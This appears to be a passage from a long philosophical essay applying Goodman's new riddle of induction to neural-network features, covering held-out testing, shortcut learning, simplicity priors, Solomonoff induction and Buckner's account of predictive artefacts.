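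Two critics in the symposium doubted how useful the guarantees are in practice. The statistician Glenn Shafer wrote that they require "cosmic sample sizes" to give interesting results. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that theories of this kind justify methods but leave particular conclusions unsupported. A traveller boarding a plane, for example, wants to know whether the current theory of aerodynamics is reliable, and would take little comfort from knowing that its inventors used a method that will eventually find a good one. Both objections are much weaker against a test on fresh held-out cases, because it evaluates one specific rule and needs only thousands of examples.

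### What the test cannot expose

All the guarantees depend on where the test cases come from. Suppose the date-switched bird feature gets all of 10,000 held-out photographs right. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy on that source is very probably at least 98%. But every photograph in the source is from before 2027, so the result has no bearing on what the feature will do in 2028. Testing another million photographs from the same source would narrow the margin, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about 2028.

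Random sampling, the first of Thorn and Schurz's conditions, is the one that fails here, because nobody in 2026 can draw a random sample of all the photographs that people will ever want to classify. Such a sample would quickly reveal the switch. Even if only one photograph in a thousand came from after the date, the chance that 10,000 random photographs included none of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005.

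Gottfried Leibniz raised this difficulty long before Goodman. In 1703 the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli explained to him how records of past deaths could give the probability that a young person would outlive an old one. In a reply that Shafer quotes, Leibniz asked who could be sure that future deaths would follow the same pattern, since "New diseases attack mankind."

Shafer makes the same complaint about machine learning. He reports that tests generally find that the order of the examples matters in the datasets researchers use to compare methods, and that researchers therefore routinely shuffle the examples first. Shuffling puts old and recent cases into both the training set and the test set, so the test can't show how a network trained only on the older cases would do on the recent ones. An engineer who trained on the earlier photographs and tested on the later ones would learn more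 about change over time, but nothing about changes that hadn't happened yet.

Besides a date, the condition could be a camera, a country, a hospital, or the fact that nobody has tampered with the file. If every test case shares the condition, features that differ only when the condition changes will get the same score.

### Equal scores and different features

By 2020 researchers had good evidence that real networks can do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many such models. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, varying only the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between copies) of 0.1 percentage points.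 On coarsely pixelated versions, accuracy averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The ordinary test hadn't distinguished between these networks, and no decision by the engineers explained the difference. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among networks trained to detect eye disease in what they called a stress test, which used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Choosing the network with the highest ordinary score would not have solved the problem, because those scores were almost identical.

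A 2018 medical study gives an example of the hidden difference. John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University. The team measured performance by the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect network gets 1.

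A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using only the image. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the patients' lungs, scored 0.861 on the combined test set.

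Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network learns a cue that predicts the label under the usual conditions, instead of the one its designers intended. The hospital cue was a real regularity, and a doctor who knew only where an X-ray came from would have been right to use it. But it couldn't help anyone decide which patients within a single hospital had pneumonia. The score of 0.931 was accurate for a mixture of two hospitals, but few doctors face such a population.

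The networks in both studies are old, but newer models have the same problem. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested leading models, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. The models often still chose the right answer after the team removed the images. They must have been using clues in the text or knowledge of what is common, so their high scores were weak evidence that they could interpret a scan. Greater capability doesn't remove the problem, because a more capable model can also make better use of incidental clues.

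### Relative to which population?

Someone who thinks that reliable prediction is enough can reply that every predicate is projectible only within some range of cases. Green emeralds give us no reason to expect green rubies. In the same way, the date-switched feature is projectible for photographs from before 2027, and the hospital cue is projectible for the mixture of X-rays on which Zech and colleagues trained their network. On this view, people make a mistake when they use the features on other images and treat the old score as evidence that they will work there.

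This reply also clarifies the dispute about non-robust features. The fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is good evidence that such features are projectible for ordinary photographs, but pictures that an attacker has altered are a different population. So it makes little sense to ask whether such a feature is projectible without specifying which pictures it will be applied to.

The reply is correct, but Goodman's riddle now arises for populations instead of predicates. A test set of bird photographs from 2026 belongs both to the population of all bird photographs and to a population made up of photographs from before 2027 and oil paintings from 2027 onward. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the source the engineer sampled. To go beyond that source, she has to judge that the new cases are like the old ones in the respects that matter, and she can't get that judgement from the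 test score.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) makes a related argument against the idea that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory. Induction always needs background assumptions, and in machine learning people make them when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Andrews argues that when researchers try to suppress these assumptions, they mistake statistical artefacts for real structure. Zech and colleagues could find the hospital cue only because they already suspected that hospitals differ in ways unrelated to lungs.

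The difficulty is worst when people act on a prediction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of nicotine stains on clothes, which predict lung cancer. A learner could estimate the relation accurately from a large sample, but the rule would fail if the government had everyone's clothes washed. Washing would remove the stains without preventing any cancer, and so change the distribution for which the guarantee held. An adversarial attack makes the same sort of change, since the attacker alters the faint pattern but not the bird.

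Strevens imagines a science that makes every prediction by looking up the most similar past cases in a vast data bank, without any laws or causal models. It might do very well while conditions stayed the same, but its scientists would have no past cases to consult about an untried laundry policy. Anyone who knows that smoking causes both the stains and the cancer can work out the policy's result. The bare projectibilist can agree that the stains are a less robust predictor than smoking, but the theory provides no way to discover this before the policy takes effect.

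An engineer can test a feature on several populations that differ in known ways, such as by camera, hospital or year. This comes closer to measuring what Valero means by robustness, and it would have exposed the hospital cue. The engineer still has to choose which differences to test, and there will always be features that agree on every population she tries but disagree on one she hasn't tried. People often choose the simpler feature in such cases.

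## The view that simpler features are the projectible ones

When several features fit every result, the usual advice, known as Occam's razor, is to choose the simplest. This seems to rule out grue. "All emeralds are green" is four words long. The grue hypothesis, written out, is "All emeralds examined before *t* are green and all other emeralds are blue". Both fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, so anyone who prefers short descriptions will choose the first.

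Goodman answered that a hypothesis's length depends on the language it is stated in, and that the grue hypothesis is shorter for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

The same thing happens without invented words. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example using the whole numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. If we measure a rule's simplicity by the highest power of *x* in its formula, "leave the number as it is" is very simple. But "round down to the nearest ten" is complex by this measure, because it gives 0 for ten of the 19 numbers, and its formula must therefore include a power of at least ten. The same rule is short if we can use the idea of rounding to state it.

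### Two emeralds

Replacing words with probabilities doesn't help. Suppose a miner will examine one emerald before *t* and another after it, and each will be green or blue. She expects emeralds to match, so her prior (the probabilities she starts with) gives 1/3 each to green–green and blue–blue and 1/6 each to the two mixed results. The first stone turns out green. The probability that the second is green is then

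$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/6}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Another miner grew up using the words "grue" and "bleen". She also expects emeralds to match and uses the same numbers, but her matching pairs are grue–grue and bleen–bleen. Since she will examine the second stone after *t*, grue–grue means a green stone followed by a blue one.

| First stone, second stone | Prior stated in green and blue | Same prior stated in grue and bleen |
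|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green, blue | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, green | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, blue | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of a second green after a first green | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before seeing the first stone, both miners thought the second was equally likely to be green or blue. When the first turned out to be green, one miner raised her probability that the second would be green to 2/3, and the other lowered hers to 1/3. Neither miscalculated. A miner who tried to have no preference by giving each row 1/4 would still put the probability at 1/2 after seeing the first stone.

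More stones wouldn't bring them together. The hypotheses "all green" and "all grue" both give probability 1 to every green emerald that someone examines before *t*. If *E* stands for any number of such emeralds, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid E)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

The ratio at the end is whatever it was at the start.

Priors and description lengths are two ways of stating the same preference. A description of ℓ bits (zeros and ones) corresponds to a probability of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the probability. The first miner in effect needs one extra bit to describe a change from green to blue, and the second needs one extra bit to describe staying green. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that "simple" is relative to a way of measuring descriptions, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution.

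### The shortest program

Computer scientists have a more careful measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written $K_U(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer *U* print *x*. The computer must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer given the right program. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses.

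Different computers give different lengths, but only up to a point. If *V* is another universal computer, then for every string *x*

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

This result, called the invariance theorem, holds because the shortest program for *x* on *V* also produces *x* on *U* if we put an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that makes *U* imitate *V*. The constant *c* is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*.

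The theorem limits how much the language can matter, but this doesn't answer Goodman, because *c* depends on the pair of computers and has no upper limit over all possible pairs. Suppose one list says "green" 1,000 times and another says "green" 900 times and then "blue" 100 times. On *U*, the second list might need a program 20 bits longer than the first, to specify where the colour changes. On *V*, which has a built-in instruction for grue, the first list might need the extra 20 bits. If the interpreters are 100 bits long, the theorem allows both results, because it only requires the lengths of each list's shortest programs on the two computers to differ by at most 100 bits. A difference of 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one, so the users of *U* and *V* could each be almost certain and still disagree about stone 901.

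The constant matters less as strings get longer. Over a million symbols, 100 bits come to only 0.0001 bits per symbol. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two computers first, their complexities per symbol converge as the string grows, but if we fix the string first, we can choose computers that make the difference as large as we like. Goodman's riddle is the second case, because we have a particular finite body of evidence and want to know what comes next. To choose the simplest universal computer, we would again need a language in which to compare computers.

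The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. He separates how much an awkward vocabulary lengthens descriptions from how fast descriptions grow as a learning problem gets larger. Using only "grue" and "bleen" might make descriptions ten times longer, or might add only a fixed number of bits if the speaker defines "green" once and reuses the definition. Neither would turn slow growth into exponential growth. A language makes a larger difference if it can't express something at all. To someone without differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be a huge table of results, no tidier than the epicycles of ancient astronomy. But speakers of either color vocabulary can define the other's words, so Aaronson thinks the choice between them matters less and less as problems get larger.

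This seems right about whether a problem is learnable from a reasonable amount of data, but it helps less in choosing between two features. A network with 10 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes 160 million bits to write out. A date switch might add another 100, which is a negligible addition, yet it reverses every prediction after the date. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could affect a prediction about emeralds. He thinks the remaining puzzle, why green fits the structure of the world and grue doesn't, is about the world and not about words, which brings back the question of natural kinds.

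### Restricting the language to what instruments can measure

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Luigi Scorzato tries to defend simplicity by limiting which languages can be used to compare theories. He starts with the problem in its worst form. If a new symbol Ξ stands for all of a theory's equations together, the theory can be written as Ξ = 0, so every theory, however complicated, can be made equally short.

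Scorzato objects to the trick, arguing that nobody can measure Ξ directly. He requires a direct measurement to give a central value and a convex range of error, which for a single quantity means a range without gaps. A single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

Suppose that someone first examines a green stone so close to *t* that she can't tell from her clock whether *t* has passed. In ordinary terms, she is slightly uncertain about both the time and the colour. In terms of grue and bleen, the stone is grue if *t* hasn't passed and bleen if it has, so her range of error splits into two separate pieces. By Scorzato's standard, she has measured colour and time directly and only inferred from them whether the stone is grue.

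The obvious reply is that a detector could measure grue directly. Scorzato argues that if the device internally combines a colour sensor and a clock, its range of error is still split in two. Reporting one large range that covers both pieces loses precision, while reporting just one piece overstates the device's precision. A truly different detector would need new physical laws and an additional measurable quantity, because the theory must still describe the many things that stay green past *t*. The grue theory therefore ends up either less accurate or longer.

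With the languages limited in this way, Scorzato defines a theory's *epistemic complexity* as the length of its assumptions in their shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Scientists should drop a theory if another is at least as accurate and at least as short, and clearly better in one of those respects.

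He also argues from everyday practice that long after *t*, someone with a bag of green emeralds and no record of when people first examined them can't tell which are grue. He compares this with the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everybody except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and then say, as briefly as anyone else, that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this word throughout science, researchers would have to ask about Bielefeld in every survey, which they don't do.

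In the bird photographs, Scorzato's requirement excludes the date-switched feature, which has the same trouble as grue near its switching date, but not the pixel feature. A camera measures each colour value with a small error, and if the pixel feature is a weighted sum of those values, its own range of error has no gaps. The same is true of the sum of 3,072 weak numbers, which an attacker can easily reverse, so the requirement doesn't exclude non-robust features. It depends on instruments rather than on what people notice.

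But it seems to fail for other switches. Suppose every file reliably records which of two camera models took the picture, and consider a feature that equals *shape* for one model and the negative of *shape* for the other. The camera model is always known, so the range of error never splits. An engineer could treat either *shape* and the camera model or the switched feature and the camera model as basic, and define the other pair from them. Convexity alone doesn't break this symmetry, which is the same one Goodman described.

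Scorzato also doesn't claim that shorter theories are more likely to be right about the future. His evidence for the rule is that it matches choices on which scientists broadly agree, in cases from gravitation to evolution, and he knows of no counterexample. Since nobody can search through every formulation of a real theory, he says scientists reasonably judge length in ordinary scientific language. But past predictions partly shaped the vocabulary of that language, so in practice the rule depends on something close to Goodman's entrenchment.

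### What is simple for a neural network

A network's architecture and training play the role of a language, because they make some functions easy to express and others hard. Engineers could build a network that favours grue by adding a fixed first layer that swaps green and blue in any picture dated after *t*. The later layers would then have to learn to undo the swap in order to treat green things alike before and after *t*.

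Ordinary networks do seem to prefer simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied Boolean functions, which take a row of yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Even with seven inputs there are 128 possible rows, and so 2¹²⁸ functions. The team gave networks random weights and looked at which functions resulted. The probability of a function *f* roughly followed

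$$P(f)\approx 2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is a measure of complexity from the Lempel–Ziv compression method, a relative of the one behind zip files. Sterkenburg, who describes the experiment, notes that the result hardly depended on how the team drew the random weights.

The preference has to be this strong to have much effect because there are so many complex functions. About 2²⁰ functions have descriptions of 20 bits, and about 2¹⁰⁰ have descriptions of 100 bits. If every function were equally likely, a random network would almost never compute a simple one. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the 20-bit functions are together about as likely as the 100-bit ones. Training data can then favour a simple function without having to overcome a much higher prior probability that the function is complex. When Mingard and colleagues combined this prior with a measure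 of how well functions fit the data, they accurately predicted which functions networks learn through ordinary training.

Not all networks have this preference. The team could vary it by moving a network from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* includes a proof that every function is equally likely in the fully chaotic limit. Such a network would be like the miner who gave each row 1/4.

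There is also evidence that the preference comes largely from the architecture rather than from how training adjusts the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings give functions that much narrower networks can also compute. It also cites experiments in which researchers tried random weights until a network fitted the training data. The resulting networks still did well on new cases.

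A feature that is simple to a person may not be simple for a network. "There is a bird in it" is a very simple description of a photograph to someone who knows what birds look like. As a function of 150,528 pixel values, it is extremely complicated, because birds vary in size, position, posture and lighting. By contrast, a ripple too faint for anyone to see is a simple function of the pixels if it always appears in the same place, because a one-layer network can detect it by adding up weighted pixel values. A preference for simple functions of pixels would therefore favour the ripple over the bird's outline.

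*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* draws a practical lesson from this that is almost the opposite of Occam's razor. Some problems in machine learning took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades. If a very simple solution to one of them suddenly works, even on held-out data, it is probably a shortcut that will fail when conditions change. The researchers therefore trained a small network and treated good performance on a hard task as a sign that the data probably contained a shortcut. They also used the small network's performance to decide how much weight to give each example when training a larger one.

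This advice is sensible for something like the hospital cue in the pneumonia study, but it is only a rule of thumb. A small network may find it easy to detect the texture of dog fur, which really is connected with dogs. The evidence is also indirect, because comparing a small network with a large one doesn't measure what people find simple, though it does show how different simplicity for networks and simplicity for people might be. If simplicity for a network made a feature legitimate, many patterns that people can't see would easily qualify, including some that depend on the camera.

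### Does generalisation need a universal bias?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a preference for short programs can have a general justification. Both concern a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every program that could be producing the data, gives each a weight that shrinks by half for every extra bit of length, and predicts with the weighted average. If $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that program *i* gives to the data *x*, and $w_i$ is the program's weight, the average is

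$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)\ \ge\ w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

We can measure a predictor's total loss as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. The inequality then means that, for every program *i*, Solomonoff's method loses at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits more than *i* does.

Suppose the method predicts the colours of emeralds and runs on a computer that favours grue, so that the program "always green" has a weight of only 2^−100. If emeralds stay green for ever, the method's total loss is at most 100 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual colour a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most 100 times. After the last of these mistakes, it always gives green a probability above one half, even though it started with the wrong language. This result is stronger than the invariance theorem seemed to offer, but it doesn't help someone who has to predict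 the next stone before those mistakes have been made.

Sterkenburg argues that simplicity contributes nothing to this guarantee. The proof requires only that every program have some weight above zero, and it doesn't matter whether short ones have more. He also objects that nobody can run the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any such predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the two possible next symbols and add the less probable one, or either if they are tied.

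Solomonoff's method escapes this problem only because it is not computable. Its defenders treat it as an ideal that real systems can approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable universal computer, and that every approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He concludes that every real learner must make restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. He applies this to the findings of Mingard and colleagues too. A network's inductive bias resembles that of one compression method, but in his view this doesn't connect the network with a universal standard of simplicity.

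Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland take the other side in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They agree that length depends on the language, and that any prior amounts to a preference for something that could be called simple. But they think pointing to particular biases leaves the main thing unexplained, because a bias can't come from experience alone. They imagine creatures that each carry a fixed table of answers, one for every input from 0 to 18, and survive a day only if their answer to that day's input is right. If every possible table is equally common at first, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance (1 in 19) on a new input, because selection has tested them only on past inputs. Evolution can improve on chance only if some tables were more common to begin with.

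Their alternative to simplicity is accessibility. A program is accessible if a short instruction is enough to obtain it, given all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with a copy on the shelf can specify it in three words. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let Solomonoff's method consult the learner's existing information, *q*, and prove that for any rival predictor *p* and any data *x*,

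$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\ \le\ I^q(p:x)+c.$$

The left side is the method's loss minus the rival's. The term $I^q(p:x)$ is the information about the data that the rival's program contains and *q* doesn't. A rival can therefore do much better only if its program contained some of the answers in advance. The paper also proves that no short program can create such information from nothing.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative would do much better. The result does little to resolve Goodman's riddle. A learner whose whole library described the world in grue terms would find the grue hypothesis easily accessible, and the theorem would hold for that learner too. If emeralds stay green, a rival who assumed so from the start counts as having had extra information about the data. Accessibility also resembles entrenchment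 more than brevity, since it depends on what earlier inquiry happens to have left in the library. Unlike entrenchment, accessibility can extend to features no person understands. A faint pixel pattern becomes accessible as soon as the learner has a stored network that detects it, even if no one can see it.

For its stronger claim, which is about real networks, the paper cites work in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network entirely on the output of random programs and brought its predictions close to Solomonoff's. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that some of this success must come from a preference the network had before training, rather than from the artificial data. They leave open how far that preference extends to short programs in general.

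Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about what a network's bias can justify. A network is a computable learner, so Putnam's construction shows that there are patterns it will never learn, however closely its bias resembles an ideal one. He advises asking which kinds of data suit a network's particular assumptions. For a faint pattern in photographs of birds, this means finding out whether the network uses it because of something about birds, cameras, or how the network processes pixels.

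## The view that some predictive features are artefacts of the method

A pattern that comes from the way a network processes photographs, and not from the birds or the cameras, could still help predict the label. Buckner developed this idea in a March 2020 preprint and revised the paper for *Nature Machine Intelligence* later that year, changing its final proposal.

### Neither noise nor signal

Buckner takes the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues to show that many of the patterns behind adversarial examples aren't noise, meaning accidents of the training set. (The alterations that Nakkiran made are among the exceptions.)

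Buckner then argues that Quine's evolutionary defence of familiar predicates gives no reason to distrust unfamiliar ones. Quine cared about what makes science productive, so his followers should welcome a feature that humans can't see if it leads to better science.

Buckner argues that the features' predictive success does not show that they are signal, meaning real aspects of the things in the pictures, because instruments regularly produce predictive patterns that do not belong to the thing observed. He calls these patterns artefacts. They are systematic and repeatable, and they arise when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. Anyone who relies on an artefact without knowing its origin may draw false conclusions, but discarding it may lose information that nothing else supplies.

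The fixed-label experiment doesn't settle whether the features are signal or artefact. The researcher Eric Wallace objected that information leaks from one network to another, since the altered pictures and their labels come from a network trained on correct labels. As Buckner reports, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have leaked. That is a good defence of their claim that the features are useful. But the two networks process pictures in much the same way, so a pattern created by this processing could be useful to both.

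### Lens flares and overshoots

When a photographer points a camera towards the sun, light reflects inside the lens and leaves bright rings or streaks in the picture. This flare is good evidence of a strong light and its rough position, but its shape and colours depend on the lens as well as the sun. Nobody at the scene would have seen the rings or streaks, and we rarely mistake them for part of it because we know what causes them.

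The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a repeating signal by adding up sine waves, because the sum is easier to work with. Suppose the signal jumps from −1 to +1 at *x* = 0, stays there until *x* = π, and then drops back. The sum of the first *n* waves is

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left[\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\dots+\frac{\sin (2n-1)x}{2n-1}\right].$$

Just after the jump, this sum rises above 1 before it settles down. Its slope is $\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\sin 2nx}{\sin x}$, which first reaches zero at $x=\pi/2n$, so the first peak is there. With 5 waves the peak is 1.182 high and 0.314 from the jump. With 125 waves it is only 0.013 from the jump, but its height is still 1.179. As *n* grows, the height approaches

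$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt\approx 1.179.$$

The signal's true value is 1, so the overshoot is about 0.179, or 9% of the jump's height of 2. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it.

The signal never reaches 1.18, though someone who took the peak at face value would think it briefly did. The peak is still an excellent sign of a nearby jump, and an engineer who knows the mathematics can subtract π/(2*n*) from its position to find exactly where the jump is.

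Neural networks also produce artefacts. Some image-generating networks build a picture by painting overlapping patches. Suppose that along one row of pixels the patches are three pixels wide and start every two pixels. Every second pixel gets paint from two patches and the pixels in between get it from one, which tends to leave stripes. In two dimensions, a pixel can get paint from one, two or four patches, which produces a faint checkerboard. In 2016, Augustus Odena and colleagues traced the checkerboards to this unevenness and reduced them by enlarging the image before applying the filter evenly. According to Buckner, the checkerboards can still contain useful information about where the edges of objects usually are.

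This example, though, concerns the pictures that networks generate, not the features they use to classify. Buckner says it is possible, and perhaps likely, that classifiers also use predictive artefacts, but he doesn't identify one. Interference between features, described in the later work on superposition, is a candidate because it depends on how a network stores those features.

### Colours that people cannot see

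Buckner also warns against calling a feature an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cells in their eyes, and many birds have four. Feathers that look dull to us may have a strong contrast that other birds can see, and a mating display may depend on that contrast to succeed. A biologist who dismissed the contrast as a quirk of birds' eyes would not understand the display.

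He contrasts this with an experience he had while working in Germany. When he cycled through a particular forest, sunlight flickering through the trees would set off a visual migraine, in which a jagged shape spreads slowly across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else during his stay, so the jagged shape perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

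The difference between the two cases is harder to state than it first appears. In both, a nervous system responds to light from outside it that an instrument could measure, whether that light flickers through the forest or reflects off feathers. The difference seems to be how much of the resulting pattern corresponds to the object. When a bird sees a contrast between two patches of feathers, the patches do reflect different light, but nothing among the trees corresponds to the jagged edge.

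### Artefacts and purposes

Whether a pattern counts as an artefact can therefore depend on what someone wants to conclude from it, as Buckner admits. Suppose engineers approximate the electrical signal of a heart with sine waves. If they want to time the heartbeat, the overshoots may help by accentuating the sudden changes that separate the phases of each beat. If they want to set the voltage of a pacemaker, the same overshoots are dangerous, because a jump from 0 to 1 millivolt would appear to peak at 1.09 millivolts. Even lens flares can be intentional. J.J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film as a sign of a bright future.

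If "artefact" just meant "unwanted pattern", the admission would ruin the theory, because calling a feature an artefact would only repeat that we don't want to use it, without giving a reason. Buckner avoids this problem by defining artefacts by their origin, since whether an overshoot comes from the heart or from the sum of sine waves doesn't depend on our purposes. But the definition is too broad as it stands, because every feature in a network, including one that responds to a bird's outline, results from an interaction between pictures and processing.

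A better test is whether the pattern would change if the method changed and the birds stayed the same. A flare changes with the lens, and an overshoot disappears if the engineer stops using sine waves. The outline of a bird should show up under many methods. The distinction is a matter of degree, but it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes or on what people notice.

Defined this way, an artefact can still be projectible. Engineers who approximate signals with sums of sine waves will get an overshoot in every new signal that has a jump. By contrast, the block edges in compressed dog pictures are in the files whichever network processes them, but they will stop predicting dogs as soon as phones save pictures differently. So showing that a feature is an artefact shows that people shouldn't read it as a description of the bird, and that they should test it again whenever they change the network.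 It doesn't show that the feature is gerrymandered or unreliable.

### Three remedies

Buckner's first remedy is to classify the features that networks use and trace each type to the design choices that produce it, such as the number of layers or the spacing of the filters. He follows the example of the work on checkerboards, and starts with Goh's distinction between ensembles and containments. He thinks science might want to keep ensembles, but that containments seem gerrymandered in the same way as grue, because a more reliable feature always predicts at least as well. That is a good reason to prefer the more reliable feature, but it isn't evidence that containments come from the network's method, as they must to be artefacts by the definition based on origin.

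His second remedy is triangulation, which he borrows from sociology. Sociologists have no perfect way to find out what people think, so they study the same question with several methods and place more trust in an answer that all of them produce. Similarly, researchers could train very different learning systems on the same pictures. A feature that all of them learned would be less likely to be an artefact of any one system.

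One difficulty, according to Buckner, is that researchers have to know what to vary. A photographer who tried five camera bodies with the same lens would get the same flare every time, and might think it was part of the landscape. Five networks that share the relevant design choice could mislead researchers in the same way. Triangulation also can't expose a pattern introduced by the cameras that took the training images, because every system trains on the same files. To detect such a pattern, researchers have to use images from different cameras.

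The third remedy, which appears only in the preprint, is to intervene on a feature and see whether anything else changes. Buckner connects it with an idea from Plato's *Sophist*, that to be real is to have causal power. The aura fails this test because the forest would not change if he took medicine to prevent the aura. Colour can pass it, since a change in the colour of the ground can greatly change how much of the sun's heat the ground absorbs, which is why climate scientists care about it.

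However, this is too strict as a test of which features support induction. Many good predictors give us no control over what they predict. A dog's fur, for example, is a good guide to its teeth, even though shaving the dog doesn't change them. Buckner himself suspects that the requirement may be too strong, and suggests that patterns that hold across a wide range of situations could be enough for some sciences.

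The published article drops intervention and proposes that scientists weigh several kinds of explanatory merit. A feature that nobody can grasp intuitively might still have merit if it is precise and accurate, holds under varied background conditions, or fits well with established theory. Weighing these merits may help a scientist decide whether to use a feature, but it won't identify artefacts. The Gibbs overshoot, for example, does well on all of these measures, since mathematicians can calculate its exact size.

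### An intervention on proteins

Buckner applies the intervention test to protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. By one estimate, a chain could take 10¹⁴³ shapes, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the right one. In 2018 AlphaFold, a system built on neural networks, won an international prediction contest at its first attempt. Buckner speculates that such networks rely on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the whole chain that people can't understand, and that these patterns resemble non-robust features.

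Predicting folds well wouldn't show that the fingerprints are more than artefacts. But if biologists could also use a network to work out how to act on a fingerprint, and this produced the fold they wanted, Buckner says that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not a mere artefact. They might, for example, add the right amount of a chaperone, a molecule that helps other proteins to fold.

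The fingerprints in the work he cites aren't quite what he describes. Each describes a small patch of a protein's surface rather than a whole chain, and they concern how two proteins bind to each other, not how one folds. But the same research group later carried out something close to his test. In *De novo design of protein interactions with learned surface fingerprints*, Gainza, Wehrle and colleagues (2023) used a network that turns the shape and chemistry of a patch into a list of numbers, and trained it so that patches that bind to each other get matching lists.

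They first tested the program's predictions by having it pick out a protein's true binding partner, in the correct position, from among 1,000 decoys. It ranked the right answer first in 18 of 31 cases where the binding part was a single helix, and in 41 of 83 other cases. The best rival method did so in 6 and 21.

They then used the fingerprints to design new proteins. One target was the spike protein of the coronavirus behind COVID-19. The program searched 140 million fingerprints for fragments that should bind to a chosen site on the spike. One of the best-ranked fragments showed no detectable binding by itself. The team built the important parts of a top-ranking fragment into larger, more stable proteins and screened 63 designs. They reported weak binding from one. Changing two amino acids at its designed contact surface weakened the binding slightly, which suggests that the predicted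 contacts contributed to it. Further mutations selected in the laboratory made the binding much stronger. Electron microscopy confirmed the predicted sites on both proteins, although the new protein bound in the orientation that was slightly less favoured in the fingerprint analysis.

The team also made proteins that bound to three other targets, and some of the designs worked without being improved in the laboratory. This is much better evidence than a held-out score, because the fingerprints guided the construction of new proteins that then behaved roughly as the team had predicted. It is hard to see how a pattern that existed only in the network's processing could lead to that result. Other design software and laboratory selection also contributed, however. The fingerprints are also less alien than Buckner's comparison suggests, because the network computes them from shape and chemistry,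 which biologists already knew to be important for binding. The result therefore gives only limited support to features with no known connection to existing science.

### Buckner's later position

In an article on how people compare machines with themselves, Buckner (2021) is more favourable to invisible features. He argues that a network's answers on adversarial examples may not be mistakes, and that people may fail to use the same features only because their perception or reasoning is weaker. He says excluding such features from science would be hard to justify without "a flat-footed form of anthropocentrism". *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* describes a related theme in his later book, that sceptics dismiss networks for supposed mistakes while overestimating how well people do.

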